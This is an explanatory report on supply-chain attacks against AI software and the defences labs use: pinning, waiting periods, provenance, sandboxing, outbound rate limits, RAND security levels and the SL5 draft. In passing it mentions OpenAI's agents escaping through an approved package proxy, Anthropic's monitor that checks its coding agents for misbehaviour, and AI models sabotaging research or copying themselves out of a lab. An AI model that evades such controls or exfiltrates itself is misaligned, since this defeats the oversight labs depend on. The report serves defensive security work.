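The scanner is also a dependency. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* explains that LiteLLM's pipeline referred to the Trivy scanner by a movable version label, so it ran the attacker's version, which took the PyPI publishing token. A scanner only needs to read the code, so a project can run it in a separate job that has no publishing token.

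### Pinning with checksums

Developers usually pin their dependencies with a lock file, which lists the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. A good lock file also includes a checksum for each package, which is a short string calculated from the package's contents. If even one character of the package changes, the checksum no longer matches and the installation fails.

The checksum matters because a version number can later point to different code, as happened when attackers moved Trivy's version labels. Someone with a stolen token could also have added a malicious file to an old, trusted version on PyPI until July 2026, when it began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation, quoted by Willison, said PyPI knew of no case in which anyone had done so.

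Anyone who had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM or Microsoft Agent Framework and did not update during the attacks was safe from the malicious releases. But pinning gives no protection when a developer updates the lock file, because the new version might be malicious. Pinning also keeps old flaws in place until someone updates.

He et al. tried to measure whether the benefit outweighs that drawback. For each of 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects, they made a copy that pinned all its direct dependencies. They then used npm's installer to reconstruct what the original and the copy would have installed at five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. They measured exposure by counting the dependency links that would automatically accept a newer version.

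Pinning reduced the average number of these open links by only about 1%, from 432 to 428. It also raised the average number of dependencies with a known flaw from 2.1 to 2.7, and the number of outdated direct dependencies from 6.0 to 8.8. These increases assume that nobody updates a pinned package by hand for a year, so they would be smaller for a team that updates regularly.

Pinning increased the exposure in large projects. In the study's statistical model, pinning changes the natural logarithm of the number of open links by about −0.519 + 0.084 ln(n), where n is the number of packages installed. That means about 23% fewer open links with 20 packages, but about 6% more with 1,000. The researchers calculated that the effect changes direction at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects had at least that many.

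This happens because npm can install several versions of one package side by side. If a project pins one version and another dependency needs a different one, npm installs both, along with each version's own dependencies. Most other installers, including Python's, must choose one version of each package. He et al. expect that pinning direct dependencies with those installers would also do little good, but would not make things worse.

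The study's title is too strong as advice for someone who runs a gateway. The study weights every open link equally, but a link to LiteLLM in a company's gateway is far more useful to an attacker than a link to a date formatter in a test program. In March, pinning LiteLLM alone would have protected a company that installed it directly. Pinning direct dependencies would not have helped Callum McMahon, who got LiteLLM through a plugin.

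He et al. do recommend lock files for finished applications, because a lock file covers indirect dependencies too. But a package can't pass its lock file on to the people who install it. In their simulation, the average reach of an attack fell by 30% when the maintainers of 100 well-chosen npm packages pinned and reviewed their dependencies on everyone's behalf, and by about 75% when npm also let those packages pass on their complete lock files. The simulation assumed that the maintainers reviewed every update immediately and never missed any malware, so the real reductions would be smaller.

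### Waiting periods

A waiting period makes the installer refuse any package version younger than a number of days the company chooses. The installer takes the newest version that is old enough. This option is recent, according to Willison's list of tools. The JavaScript installers pnpm and Yarn added it in September 2025, and npm followed in February 2026. Python's standard installer, pip, began to accept a fixed cut-off date in January 2026 and a number of days in April.

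The setting is free and takes a few minutes to switch on. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), on the March attacks, recommends applying it to a developer's whole machine so that nobody has to remember it. This should normally also cover packages that a coding agent installs, which is useful because agents tend to fetch new versions quickly.

PyPI uses three days as its example, which would have been more than enough for the three malicious releases of agent packages. In October the malicious LiteLLM was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes, and the two versions of Microsoft Agent Framework were up for less than an hour. LiteLLM said that its malicious versions in March were available for about 40 minutes, as Penligent also reports, but PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI carried out the quarantine, so its figure is probably the better one, and it is still less than 4% of three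 days.

PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the March versions. This is still far below the 434,000 build pipelines in CloudSEK's data.

A waiting period in pip has no effect on container images. In October, someone who fetched LiteLLM's "latest" image would have received the malware no matter how they had configured pip. Container images need a separate rule or a pinned checksum.

The bigger drawback is that the same rule delays urgent fixes. Suppose a project discloses a flaw and publishes the fix simultaneously, and attacks begin 20 hours later, as they did with one Langflow flaw. A company with a strict 72-hour rule installs the fix at hour 72 and is exposed to attacks for 52 hours. A company that updates daily, with no waiting period, is exposed for at most four hours. AI models may shorten the 20-hour gap, and this concern led LiteLLM to distribute some fixes privately.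 If attacks start within an hour or two of disclosure, a strict rule will leave companies exposed for nearly three days.

Security fixes can be exempted from the waiting period. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two popular tools that propose updates automatically, already do this by default. In pip, a developer can override the rule for a single install. Automatic tools can't identify a fix that maintainers release without an advisory, so that fix still has to wait. It seems sensible to exempt only the version named in the advisory, because exempting everything newer would let in a malicious release that followed a real fix.

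Waiting also does little against a patient attacker. In early 2024, someone who had spent about two years gaining the trust of the maintainer of xz, a compression tool, hid a backdoor in two releases. The backdoor was public for about five weeks before Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while investigating why his logins had become slightly slower.

### Who finds the malware

Waiting periods work only if somebody finds the malware during the wait. One objection is that people who wait rely on others to install the package first and get infected. If everyone waited three days, nobody would be infected in that time, so nobody would report the malware and it would reach everybody on the fourth day.

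Registries and security companies run malware scanners, which examine the files of each new release for signs such as code that collects passwords. Notebookcheck reports that in a campaign called TrapDoor, which spread 384 malicious package versions across three registries, the security company Socket detected malware in a median of 5 minutes 27 seconds. Socket sells this service, and the median excludes any malware it missed.

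The March attack on LiteLLM supports the objection better, because a user found the malware only after it froze his computer. PyPI received the first of 13 user reports 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later.

Most of the other cases fit the reply. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine of telnyx, although this came 3 hours 42 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM credits researchers at the security company Aikido with discovering the wave of attacks in May that included TanStack. Aikido also detected the Mastra attack, and Microsoft (2026) reported it to npm, which removed the packages. In October a researcher at Upwind reported the malicious LiteLLM release 27 minutes after it reached PyPI. It is unclear who found the malware in Microsoft Agent Framework.

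So the objection looks weaker than it sounds, at least for popular packages. Security companies compete to be the first to find malware in them, and their scanners would keep working even if every customer waited. Some of the 15 systems that installed Claude's malicious package from PyPI were scanners of this kind. Many ordinary users won't wait either.

A three-day wait may not be long enough for anyone to look at an obscure package. He et al. cite a 2020 study by Ohm et al. in which malicious packages stayed available for 209 days on average. Detection has improved a great deal since then, but a package with 50 users still attracts much less attention than LiteLLM.

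Scanners also miss some threats. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, plus new versions of existing ones, so nobody can check every warning by hand. A package that is minutes old also has no track record. StepSecurity, which sells a service that screens packages before developers can install them, makes this point about the 15 systems that installed Claude's package when it was about an hour old.

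Malware can also be in a dependency of the package that a company is checking. The attacker changed each of the 141 Mastra packages only by adding a dependency with a name very close to that of a popular date library. Makari reports that a separate account had published this imitation a day earlier. A scan of only Mastra's own code would have found nothing suspicious.

### Signing and provenance

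A signature proves that a package came from whoever holds a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. A provenance attestation adds a signed statement of which source code and pipeline produced the package. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that an inventory lists what software contains, whereas signed provenance also records how it was made.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for how well a project protects and documents its builds. Sigstore lets a pipeline sign its output with a key that expires within minutes, and it records each signature in a public log. Trusted Publishing, which LiteLLM adopted after the March attack, also uses short-lived credentials, but for uploading packages. On PyPI, projects that use it through the standard GitHub tool have produced attestations by default since October 2024, so many maintainers can provide them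 with almost no extra work.

These methods are good at catching packages that bypassed the normal pipeline. If a project always publishes attestations and one release has none, something is probably wrong. Willison noticed a simpler sign, which is that the malicious versions of both Axios and LiteLLM appeared in the registries in March without a matching release on GitHub. Such signs help only if a person or program checks for them before installing. After the Axios incident, OpenAI began deploying software that checks the provenance of new packages.

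Provenance can't show whether the code is safe. The TanStack attacker exploited a mistake in the project's pipeline settings, and the pipeline then published the malware under TanStack's identity. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) notes that npm received what looked like legitimate releases, with signatures and provenance. The October attack on LiteLLM had the same result.

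Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, written after the March attack, was too optimistic about Trusted Publishing. It recommended the system, saying it "eliminates the attack vector entirely", which is fair if the attack vector is a stolen PyPI token. But Mozilla.ai, which offers a rival to LiteLLM, also wrote that an attacker with a developer's account could not publish a malicious package under this system. In October the attacker did roughly that, using LiteLLM staff's GitHub tokens to run the pipeline.

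In a survey that Willison summarises, Filippo Valsorda looked for the root cause of 18 compromises of open-source projects in 2024 and 2025. About five came from stolen long-lived credentials, the problem Trusted Publishing addresses. Five came from phishing, four from flaws in automated GitHub jobs, three from maintainers who handed control to someone untrustworthy, and one from an expired internet domain. Trusted Publishing might also have made some of the phishing less useful, but it would not have helped with the flawed jobs, because those jobs run inside the trusted pipeline.

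A more demanding check is to compare the package with the project's public source code, which Mozilla.ai recommends for critical dependencies. This would have exposed the March attack, because LiteLLM's code on GitHub was clean and the package on PyPI was not. It would probably have exposed the October attack too, even though the signature was genuine, because the attacker had made the pipeline take its code from a different repository with a similar name.

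Few companies will do this comparison by hand, since two untampered builds of the same code can differ in small ways, such as how they compress files. Google's OSS Rebuild project automates it by rebuilding popular packages from source and ignoring the harmless differences. When the project launched in July 2025, Willison counted about 9,500 packages in its data, including 5,028 from PyPI. A rebuild takes time, so this check would work best with a waiting period.

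### Human review

In human review, a person reads a proposed change and approves or rejects it. A reviewer can notice things that no list or signature contains, such as a date library that opens network connections for no good reason. Human review also takes by far the most labor of any check. Li and colleagues needed about two person-months to judge their 3,428 flagged cases and some smaller samples. At 160 working hours a month, that is under six minutes per case, but these were short alerts that a program had already picked out. Reading a complete update to a large package takes much longer.

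Experts don't always agree either. When two of the researchers separately judged a sample of possible flaws in the skills' own code, their agreement score was 0.62, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The score was 0.96 for flaws in dependencies, where the criteria were more mechanical.

Review can fail because people read the wrong code, as anyone who checked LiteLLM's code on GitHub in March did. It can also fail because an attacker poses as the reviewer, as in October, when the attacker used a stolen token to approve the release. Requiring two people to approve a release therefore only ensures that two accounts approve it, unless each approval needs something a thief can't copy, such as a physical key.

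Still, review helped in October. According to Jensen and Wang, the attacker took a "noisier approach" because the first change wasn't approved, and someone watching for changes to the protections might have noticed it.

AI models are making review easier. McMahon used Claude to help confirm that the March package was malicious and to decide what to do, and it suggested the right PyPI address for reporting it. But the package had already crashed his computer, so his case is weak evidence of how well a model would do on thousands of ordinary updates.

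### The checks against five cases

The table shows whether each check would have helped against four malicious releases and one accidental flaw, the Langflow vulnerability that attackers began exploiting within 20 hours. "Yes" means the check would have protected a company that used it properly, and "afterwards" means it would only have helped the company find and clean up affected machines.

| Check | LiteLLM, March | TanStack, May | LiteLLM, October | Microsoft Agent Framework, November | Langflow flaw, March |
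|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component inventory | Afterwards | Afterwards | Afterwards | Afterwards | Shows which servers need the fix |
| Vulnerability scanner | Afterwards | Afterwards | Afterwards | Afterwards | Yes, once the flaw was public |
| Pinning with checksums | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it keeps the flawed version |
| 72-hour waiting period | Yes | Yes | Yes for packages, no for container images | Yes | No, it delays the fix |
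| Malware scanner | No, a user noticed first | Too late for OpenAI | A security company reported it after 27 minutes | Unclear | No |
| Provenance attestation | Only if LiteLLM had already been publishing them | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Comparison with source code | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Unclear | No |
| Human review | Not by reading the code on GitHub | Perhaps, of the pipeline settings | No, the attacker had two engineers' tokens | Unclear | Perhaps, before release |

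Pinning and waiting periods are most effective against the malicious releases. Neither requires the company to recognise malware, although a waiting period helps only if somebody else finds it in time. They are least effective against the Langflow flaw, for which the right response is a vulnerability scanner and a quick update. A company therefore needs vulnerability scanning as well as pinning and waiting periods, plus a rule for which updates can skip the wait.

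The table makes pinning look more effective than it is because it assumes that nobody updated during the attack. A company with a lock file but no waiting period risks installing a malicious version each time it updates, so updating more often increases its risk.

### How many projects use these checks

Pinning is the only check with reasonable figures on actual use, and the most relevant ones come from the March attack. Daniel Hnyk, whose analysis Willison describes, found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. This is less alarming than it sounds, because these packages are meant for other people to install, and maintainers often leave the version open on purpose to avoid conflicts with other software. Still, for those packages, only the final user's lock file or waiting period could have kept the malicious versions out.

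PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installs were unpinned and took the newest version. The estimate comes from dividing the 119,000 malicious downloads by the 152 minutes of exposure, or about 780 a minute, and comparing that with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 a minute. It counts installs rather than companies, so a few busy build systems could account for a large share. Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads over a shorter exposure of 46 minutes, which would put the unpinned share nearer 60%.

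For software in general, He and colleagues found that 44% of the popular, active GitHub projects they sampled had stored a lock file with their code, and that JavaScript developers had been pinning more since about 2020, after years of pinning less. Developers of small experimental projects may well be less careful.

There is much less data on signing and inventories. When PyPI launched attestations in 2024, about 20,000 packages were set up to produce them by default. That was a small fraction of the registry, and the figure does not separate AI software from other packages. There seems to be no published count of how many AI projects keep a component inventory.

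Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in 2024 that few developers signed the models they uploaded to Hugging Face, although the site let them. They thought the likely reason was the work of managing a signing key. Sigstore removes most of that work, so more developers may sign their models now.

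## Limiting what a compromised tool can reach

Every way of checking dependencies misses something, so an organisation should expect a malicious package to run on one of its machines eventually and limit in advance what that package could reach. These limits work even when nobody has recognised the malware. They also help against accidental flaws and agents that go beyond their instructions.

### Credentials

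Each credential should have only the permissions its job needs, unlike the token on LiteLLM's agent platform, which could control the company's whole GitHub organisation. Narrow permissions also shorten the clean-up after an attack. Anyone who ran October's malicious LiteLLM had to replace every credential the computer could reach, which could be anywhere from a few to hundreds.

Usage caps limit a key in a similar way. In the case Wiz investigated, the thief averaged more than seven requests a second with one stolen key. If the owner had capped the key at 1,000 requests a day, the thief would have reached the cap in a little over two minutes. The owner has to set that cap with the AI provider, because a gateway's budgets apply only to the virtual keys it issues, and a thief with the real key can bypass the gateway.

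A stolen credential with a short lifetime soon becomes useless. A master key that expired daily would have closed the route into LiteLLM in October. But thieves can act quickly (in Wiz's case, someone tested the key within 30 minutes), and malware that stays on a machine can collect each new credential as it arrives. Keys to AI models are harder to protect this way because they usually work until someone cancels them.

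An organisation has to cancel a key through the service that issued it, so it needs a list of its keys and what each one is for. It also helps to practise replacing them, because a team that can swap a key in five minutes without breaking anything will do it on suspicion alone, rather than put it off for fear of an outage.

Another measure is to keep keys out of the agent's process, meaning the running program and its memory. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* recommends credential proxies for this. A credential proxy adds the real key after a request has left the agent, as a model gateway does for AI providers, but it can do this for any service. Malware inside the agent then can't find the key in memory or environment variables. It can still send requests through the proxy while it runs, so the proxy has to restrict what it forwards.

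The October attack on LiteLLM exposed the weakness of this arrangement, because the malware was in the gateway itself, next to the keys. A proxy should therefore be a small program with few dependencies and infrequent updates. LiteLLM is nearly the opposite, since it supports many providers and has frequent releases.

### Isolation and outgoing connections

A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses the software inside it can use. Containers, a common kind, share the core of the host machine's operating system, while each virtual machine runs its own. Virtual machines are usually harder to break out of, but they take longer to start and use more memory.

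Either kind can fail. In 2025, Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to AI chips and which much AI software depends on. The flaw let code escape from its container (Kerravala, 2026, *Nvidia built the AI factory*). It is therefore unwise to keep valuable credentials on the machine that hosts a sandbox.

NVIDIA's design for companies moves agents off employees' laptops and onto a separate virtual machine for each user. A laptop holds browser passwords and login tokens unrelated to the agent's task, and October's malware searched for both.

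Release pipelines should install dependencies and run tests in one job, and publish the result from another job with its own account. Malware in a dependency would then run in the first job, which has no publishing token to steal. This split would probably have protected LiteLLM's PyPI token in March and the certificate in OpenAI's signing job. However, malware in the first job could still alter the package before the second job publishes it.

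Malware that steals credentials has to send them somewhere. A default-deny rule blocks every outgoing connection except those to approved addresses, so a build job that can reach only its package registry and code repository can't contact an attacker's server. The rule is weaker if attackers can use an approved address. Shai-Hulud, an npm worm that spread in September 2025, posted stolen credentials on GitHub, which most programmers' machines have to reach. The package proxy that OpenAI's agents escaped through was also an approved address.

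### Why a rate limit protects weights but not keys

An organisation can also cap how fast data leaves. At a cap of 1 megabyte per second, copying a one-terabyte (a million megabytes) set of weights would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Copying a 50-byte key would take one twenty-thousandth of a second.

The cap gives defenders days to notice the theft of a model, but it doesn't give them time to notice the theft of a key. If they notice a model theft after two days, the thief has about 17% of the weights, which is not a working model. If nobody is monitoring, the cap delays the theft but doesn't prevent it.

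The cap has to cover the whole environment, because a hundred machines limited to 1 megabyte per second each could together send out the terabyte in under three hours. An attacker can also shrink the weights by rounding each number from two bytes to half a byte, a common way to make models cheaper to run. This lowers the model's quality somewhat but cuts the transfer time for one machine at that limit from 11.6 days to 2.9.

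A very low cap on outbound data is also impractical for a lab that serves customers. PayPal's gateway alone handles about 200 billion tokens a day. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is 0.8 terabytes a day, or about 9 megabytes per second, counting both questions and answers. A lab with many customers of that size must send out far more than 1 megabyte per second. It could set a strict cap on its research systems and a separate one on its public service, where most legitimate outbound traffic is text.

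Research secrets, like keys and unlike weights, can be so small that a rate limit would not protect them. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, pointed out that an important research idea may be only a couple of lines of code. She considered such ideas even harder to protect than weights.

### How Anthropic protects its weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for the stronger protections it applies to its more capable models. Anthropic counts more than 100 controls, most of which follow established practice at other companies.

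Anthropic considers its outgoing rate limit the more experimental one. In 2025 it called the limit "preliminary" and expected to eventually lower it until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to copy a model unnoticed. It did not publish the rate, so nobody outside can do the calculation above for Claude. To introduce the limit, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also made suspicious transfers easier to spot. The company thought it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

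An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. Stolen tokens, which were enough to approve LiteLLM's October release, would not satisfy the physical-key requirement. Malware could still misuse properly approved access until that access expired.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls on weights, including these two. The table gives five of the others, with an assessment of how well each would work against a malicious package on an employee's computer.

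| Control | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software allowlist | Lets only approved programs run on employees' devices | A Python package runs inside Python, which such lists usually approve |
| Approved devices | Lets only company-managed devices log in to systems with weights | The infected computer may be an approved device |
| Hourly login | Makes privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour | The attacker has up to an hour, or longer if the malware stays |
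| Network check | Rejects sensitive requests from outside approved networks, even with a valid token | The attacker can work from inside the network |
| Storage restrictions | Prevents anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's control | Other ways of sending data out need their own limits |

The network check is probably the most useful of the five against the attacks of 2026. In March and October, the malware sent credentials to attackers who planned to use them from their own computers. With this check, a stolen token won't work from those computers, so the attacker has to keep working through the infected machine, where the company is more likely to notice.

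Rules about people's access to model weights don't cover the programs that train and run models. These programs read the weights constantly, so a colleague can't approve each read. A malicious package inside an inference server would already have access to the weights. The remaining defences are to let as few programs as possible read the weights, check those programs closely and limit what data can leave. Anthropic requires signed code changes and, for some changes, extra reviews in the repositories that hold weights and security software.

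Keeping few copies of a model's weights is hard for a company that sells access through other companies. Claude runs on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as Anthropic's own, so its weights have to be in several places. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including code review by more than one person and separation from other systems.

Both documents describe what the controls are meant to do. Outside auditors suggested improvements to the original design, and paid testers simulate attacks, but neither document reports how far the testers got. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its controls had exceptions and bypasses, which it was trying to reduce. An attacker needs only one exception or bypass, so the number of them may matter more than the number of controls listed.

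Other labs have described similar measures. In June 2024 OpenAI wrote that it already required approval from more than one person for access to storage with sensitive weights, and allowed its research systems to connect only to approved internet addresses. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, proposed, as an option for the future, that staff open its better-protected models only from hardened workstations with extra logging.

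### NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform

Some new products, such as NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, launched on 28 September 2026, apply these limits from outside the agent. NVIDIA (2026) compares the platform to the web browser, which made the internet safer by isolating web pages rather than trusting the people who wrote them. The comparison is a good one, but isolation in browsers also takes a lot of upkeep. One recent version of Chrome fixed 327 vulnerabilities, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA「NemoClaw」「OpenShell」に複数脆弱性* (2026).

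The main part of the platform is OpenShell, an open-source program that runs each agent in a sandbox. NVIDIA (2026) divides it into four components. The gateway creates the sandboxes and manages their rules. The sandbox restricts the agent's files and processes. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks each outgoing request and handles the credentials, much like the credential proxy described above. The policy prover checks mathematically that a set of rules never grants more access than the organisation's chosen maximum.

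The other part, Sentry, is optional and runs on a separate NVIDIA processor that handles network traffic, so an attacker who took over the main processor would not automatically control Sentry. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that Sentry can cut off a misbehaving agent within milliseconds. That would be fast enough to interrupt the copying of weights but perhaps not to stop the theft of a key.

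The published measurements are about speed. NVIDIA reports that the cloud company CoreWeave started sandboxes more than three times as fast on NVIDIA's new processors as on a leading conventional one, and that a single rack could run over 11,000 agent environments. People are more likely to use sandboxes that start quickly, but these measurements don't show how well the sandboxes contain what runs inside them.

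The best public evidence on that question is a set of 18 flaws that NVIDIA fixed in OpenShell and a related product, NemoClaw, in August, a month before the launch. Security NEXT reports that two of the OpenShell flaws scored 9.9 out of 10 for severity and that one of these let code escape from the sandbox. A less severe flaw let software bypass the network rules on Linux. The policy prover can't catch errors like these, because it checks the rules and not the code that enforces them. Finding and fixing flaws is normal for new software, and NVIDIA's documentation still listed OpenShell as version 0.1.2 in late September.

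NVIDIA also claims that OpenShell could have stopped OpenAI's agents from hacking Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says its new OpenShell platform can stop AI agents from going rogue*. This is possible but unproven, and would depend on how OpenAI had written the rules. A rule allowing package installation would still have let the agents connect to the proxy, but OpenShell might have blocked unusual requests to it, or Sentry might have detected the behaviour.

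Vuksan adds that a rule can determine whether an agent may install a package, but not whether the package is genuine. His company, ReversingLabs, is one of NVIDIA's partners and sells tools for checking packages, so he has an interest in both the platform and such checks. He also warns that Sentry depends on specific NVIDIA hardware, which limits how open the platform is.

More than 100 organisations are involved with the platform, including Anthropic and Microsoft. CBS News says they use it, while Mascellino says they work with it. Mascellino's description is safer because some of them are security companies that supply parts of the platform. Their involvement does not show that any lab relies on the platform to protect its weights.

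### The cost to researchers

AI researchers try out many tools and often need access to code and models at short notice. Thiergart, who helps lead a group working on defences against the most capable governments, said that the strict compartments common in secret US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. Google DeepMind acknowledged in its 2024 framework that stronger security could slow innovation.

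Some of these measures take little time. If logging in takes 30 seconds, a researcher who has to do it every hour loses four minutes in an eight-hour day, or about 0.8%. Waiting for a colleague's approval can take much longer, particularly if a training run fails at three in the morning. Such delays encourage people to create emergency exceptions, which then need protecting too. LiteLLM relaxed its release approvals under similar pressure.

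Anthropic says its stricter code reviews did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because Claude helps review routine changes. This seems plausible for small edits, though the company gave no measurements. Part of the defence against bad code therefore now relies on Claude's judgement. The company also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security and related roles.

Anthropic has been more candid about the limits on its own coding agents. As of February 2026, it ran only some of them in sandboxes. Claude Code usually asked employees before running commands they had not already allowed, but Anthropic found that this review offered little protection even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. Nearly every request was harmless, so people stopped paying attention. Most users also approved code changes and simple commands automatically.

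Anthropic has a second model check at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of its employees. The checker flags around 10,000 cases a week. Another model filters out common false alarms, and a researcher reads summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. The checker caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks in a test, but it looks for misbehaviour by the agent itself, so the result may not apply to malicious packages.

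NVIDIA's design for companies has the same difficulty, because it requires a person to approve every agent action that changes something. An employee who gets 200 such requests a day is unlikely to read them all carefully. Approval should work better for access to weights, where requests are rarer and a second person has to consider a stated reason. It makes sense for labs to save human approval for a few decisions like that and use sandboxes and fixed rules for routine work.

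Besides taking up researchers' time, the strictest protections might prevent a lab from offering its model to customers. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab could keep serving a model at all while defending it against a government that had made stealing it a priority.

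## Proposed security levels and what they require of outside software

How much protection a lab needs depends on who might attack it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), sets out a commonly used scale that sorts attackers into five classes and proposes a level of security to match each.

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and collected 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing a password to seizing a data centre by military force. Three are supply chain attacks, which reach a lab through the services and equipment it uses, the outside code it builds into its programs, or the vendors that hold its information. Malware entered OpenAI through outside code, in Axios and TanStack, and Mercor was a vendor that held labs' information.

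The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method in one operation against an average technology company with basic security. For example, they gave criminal groups and insiders a 60% to 80% chance of success with bribery or willing helpers, but amateurs 20% at most. RAND generally placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers had more than a 20% chance of success, so programmes to catch disloyal employees begin at the third level. The experts agreed much more in their estimates for weak attackers than in those for governments.

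### How the demands grow

RAND calls the attacker classes Operational Capacity 1 to 5 (OC1 to OC5) and the defences Security Level 1 to 5 (SL1 to SL5). SL1 should stop amateurs, as well as more experienced hackers who attack at random. SL2 should stop most professional hackers who make only a moderate effort or have not singled out their target. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most routine operations by the leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, which can run more than 100 such operations a year. SL5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable governments give top priority.

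Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table lists what RAND adds at each level for outside software and for the devices that developers use.

| Level | Outside software and suppliers | Updates and devices |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Check the security reputation of important software before adopting it | Install updates within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases; run antivirus software |
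| SL2 | Have the security team review every new vendor and supplier | Install security updates within 7 days on employees' devices and 21 days on production systems; keep weights off laptops |
| SL3 | Keep an inventory of all installed software; require suppliers to be as secure as the lab; use as little outside code as possible near the weights | Install critical updates within 2 days on employees' devices and 7 days on production systems; keep devices that break security rules off the network |
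| SL4 | Run only approved programs; require SLSA Level 3, a standard for trustworthy builds, for all software | Use stripped-down devices, such as Chromebooks, for sensitive access |
| SL5 | Use only software that the lab wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source | Work with the weights in person on an isolated network, and never alone |

The biggest change comes between SL3 and SL4. At SL3, a lab keeps a list of forbidden software and can install most other software. At SL4, the security team must review and approve all software before it runs on a sensitive device. RAND says that popular machine learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies, and that securing or replacing them would take "a very significant effort". Many agent frameworks would probably fail for the same reason. But RAND allows an exception for an "important business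 need", which a lab in a hurry could claim for almost any tool.

RAND describes SLSA as helpful but not a guarantee. It doesn't cover a package's dependencies, so the lab has to verify those separately.

None of the five levels includes a waiting period for new package versions, an option the main installers added only after RAND had published its report. A three-day wait for every new version would make a lab miss SL3's two-day deadline for critical updates unless it exempted security fixes. RAND's update deadlines are slow compared with recent attacks. Attackers targeted one Langflow flaw within 20 hours, so a production server that met SL3's seven-day deadline could still have been exposed for six days.

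RAND also requires two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker had a 10% chance of getting through each layer, two layers would cut the overall chance to 1% and four would cut it to 0.01%. These figures hold only if no single thing can open several layers at once, as one GitHub token could at LiteLLM in October.

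### The SL5 Standard

In 2024, RAND judged that no organisation could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make it achievable. About 100 people are working on technical questions for the group, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data centre operators. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to its first draft, though contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

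The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. It is meant to protect a lab's most dangerous or valuable models, the research and software that could help a rival build similar ones, and the lab models' input and output data. An attacker could use the inputs to plant hidden behaviour in a model and the outputs to train a copy.

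The task force mainly has in mind a lab that has almost automated AI research. Such a lab would earn more by using its best model for research than by selling access to it. Focusing on this case partly avoids the question of how to serve customers under the strictest protections, because the network in the draft has no public-facing systems.

Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models that sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab as insider threats. They expect many defences to work against both spies and models, but this version has no measures specifically for models.

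The draft is an "overlay" on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. It quotes existing controls and adds what SL5 requires, so an organisation that already follows the catalogue can see what is new. For example, the catalogue has a control for running only approved programs, and the overlay adds that nobody may write and run code interactively on the systems that hold the weights. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, mainly covers things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips. The task force plans to add the rest later.

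The proposed network has no connection to the outside world, although it can join several sites over encrypted lines. It contains "Weight Enclaves", which hold the models and every program that reads their weights. Each enclave sits in a single facility, runs only tested and signed code, and has a physical cap on outgoing data.

Rules are looser on the rest of the network, where researchers and AI models can run code that nobody has fully reviewed, as long as it stays in a confined environment with few privileges. In all the buildings, though, the draft bans wireless devices, requires at least two authorised people to be present, and lets only the most thoroughly vetted staff enter without an escort.

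### Supply chain rules written for hardware

Most of the draft's supply chain rules are about hardware. A lab has to keep an inventory of its suppliers, assess them continuously, buy from more than one where it can, and inspect components for tampering. It also has to write security requirements into its contracts and make contractors pass them on to subcontractors.

These rules fit open-source software badly. A lab that installs a free package usually has no contract with its developer in which to set the requirements. The draft would also have labs screen some outside developers, but many maintainers have never met the people who use their code, and nobody knew the real identity of the trusted contributor behind the xz backdoor. The draft has no separate rules for open-source packages, though the task force has a software working group and may address this in a later version.

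The rule that would most affect packages covers all outside data, including code. The lab must hold everything from outside in a staging area, physically separate from its internal systems, until an automated scan clears it. If the scan flags something, the lab quarantines it, and people review all the quarantined material or a sample. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody knows how to make such scans reliable against sophisticated attackers. They hope research will solve the problem, but that hope is a weak basis for a defence against the most capable governments.

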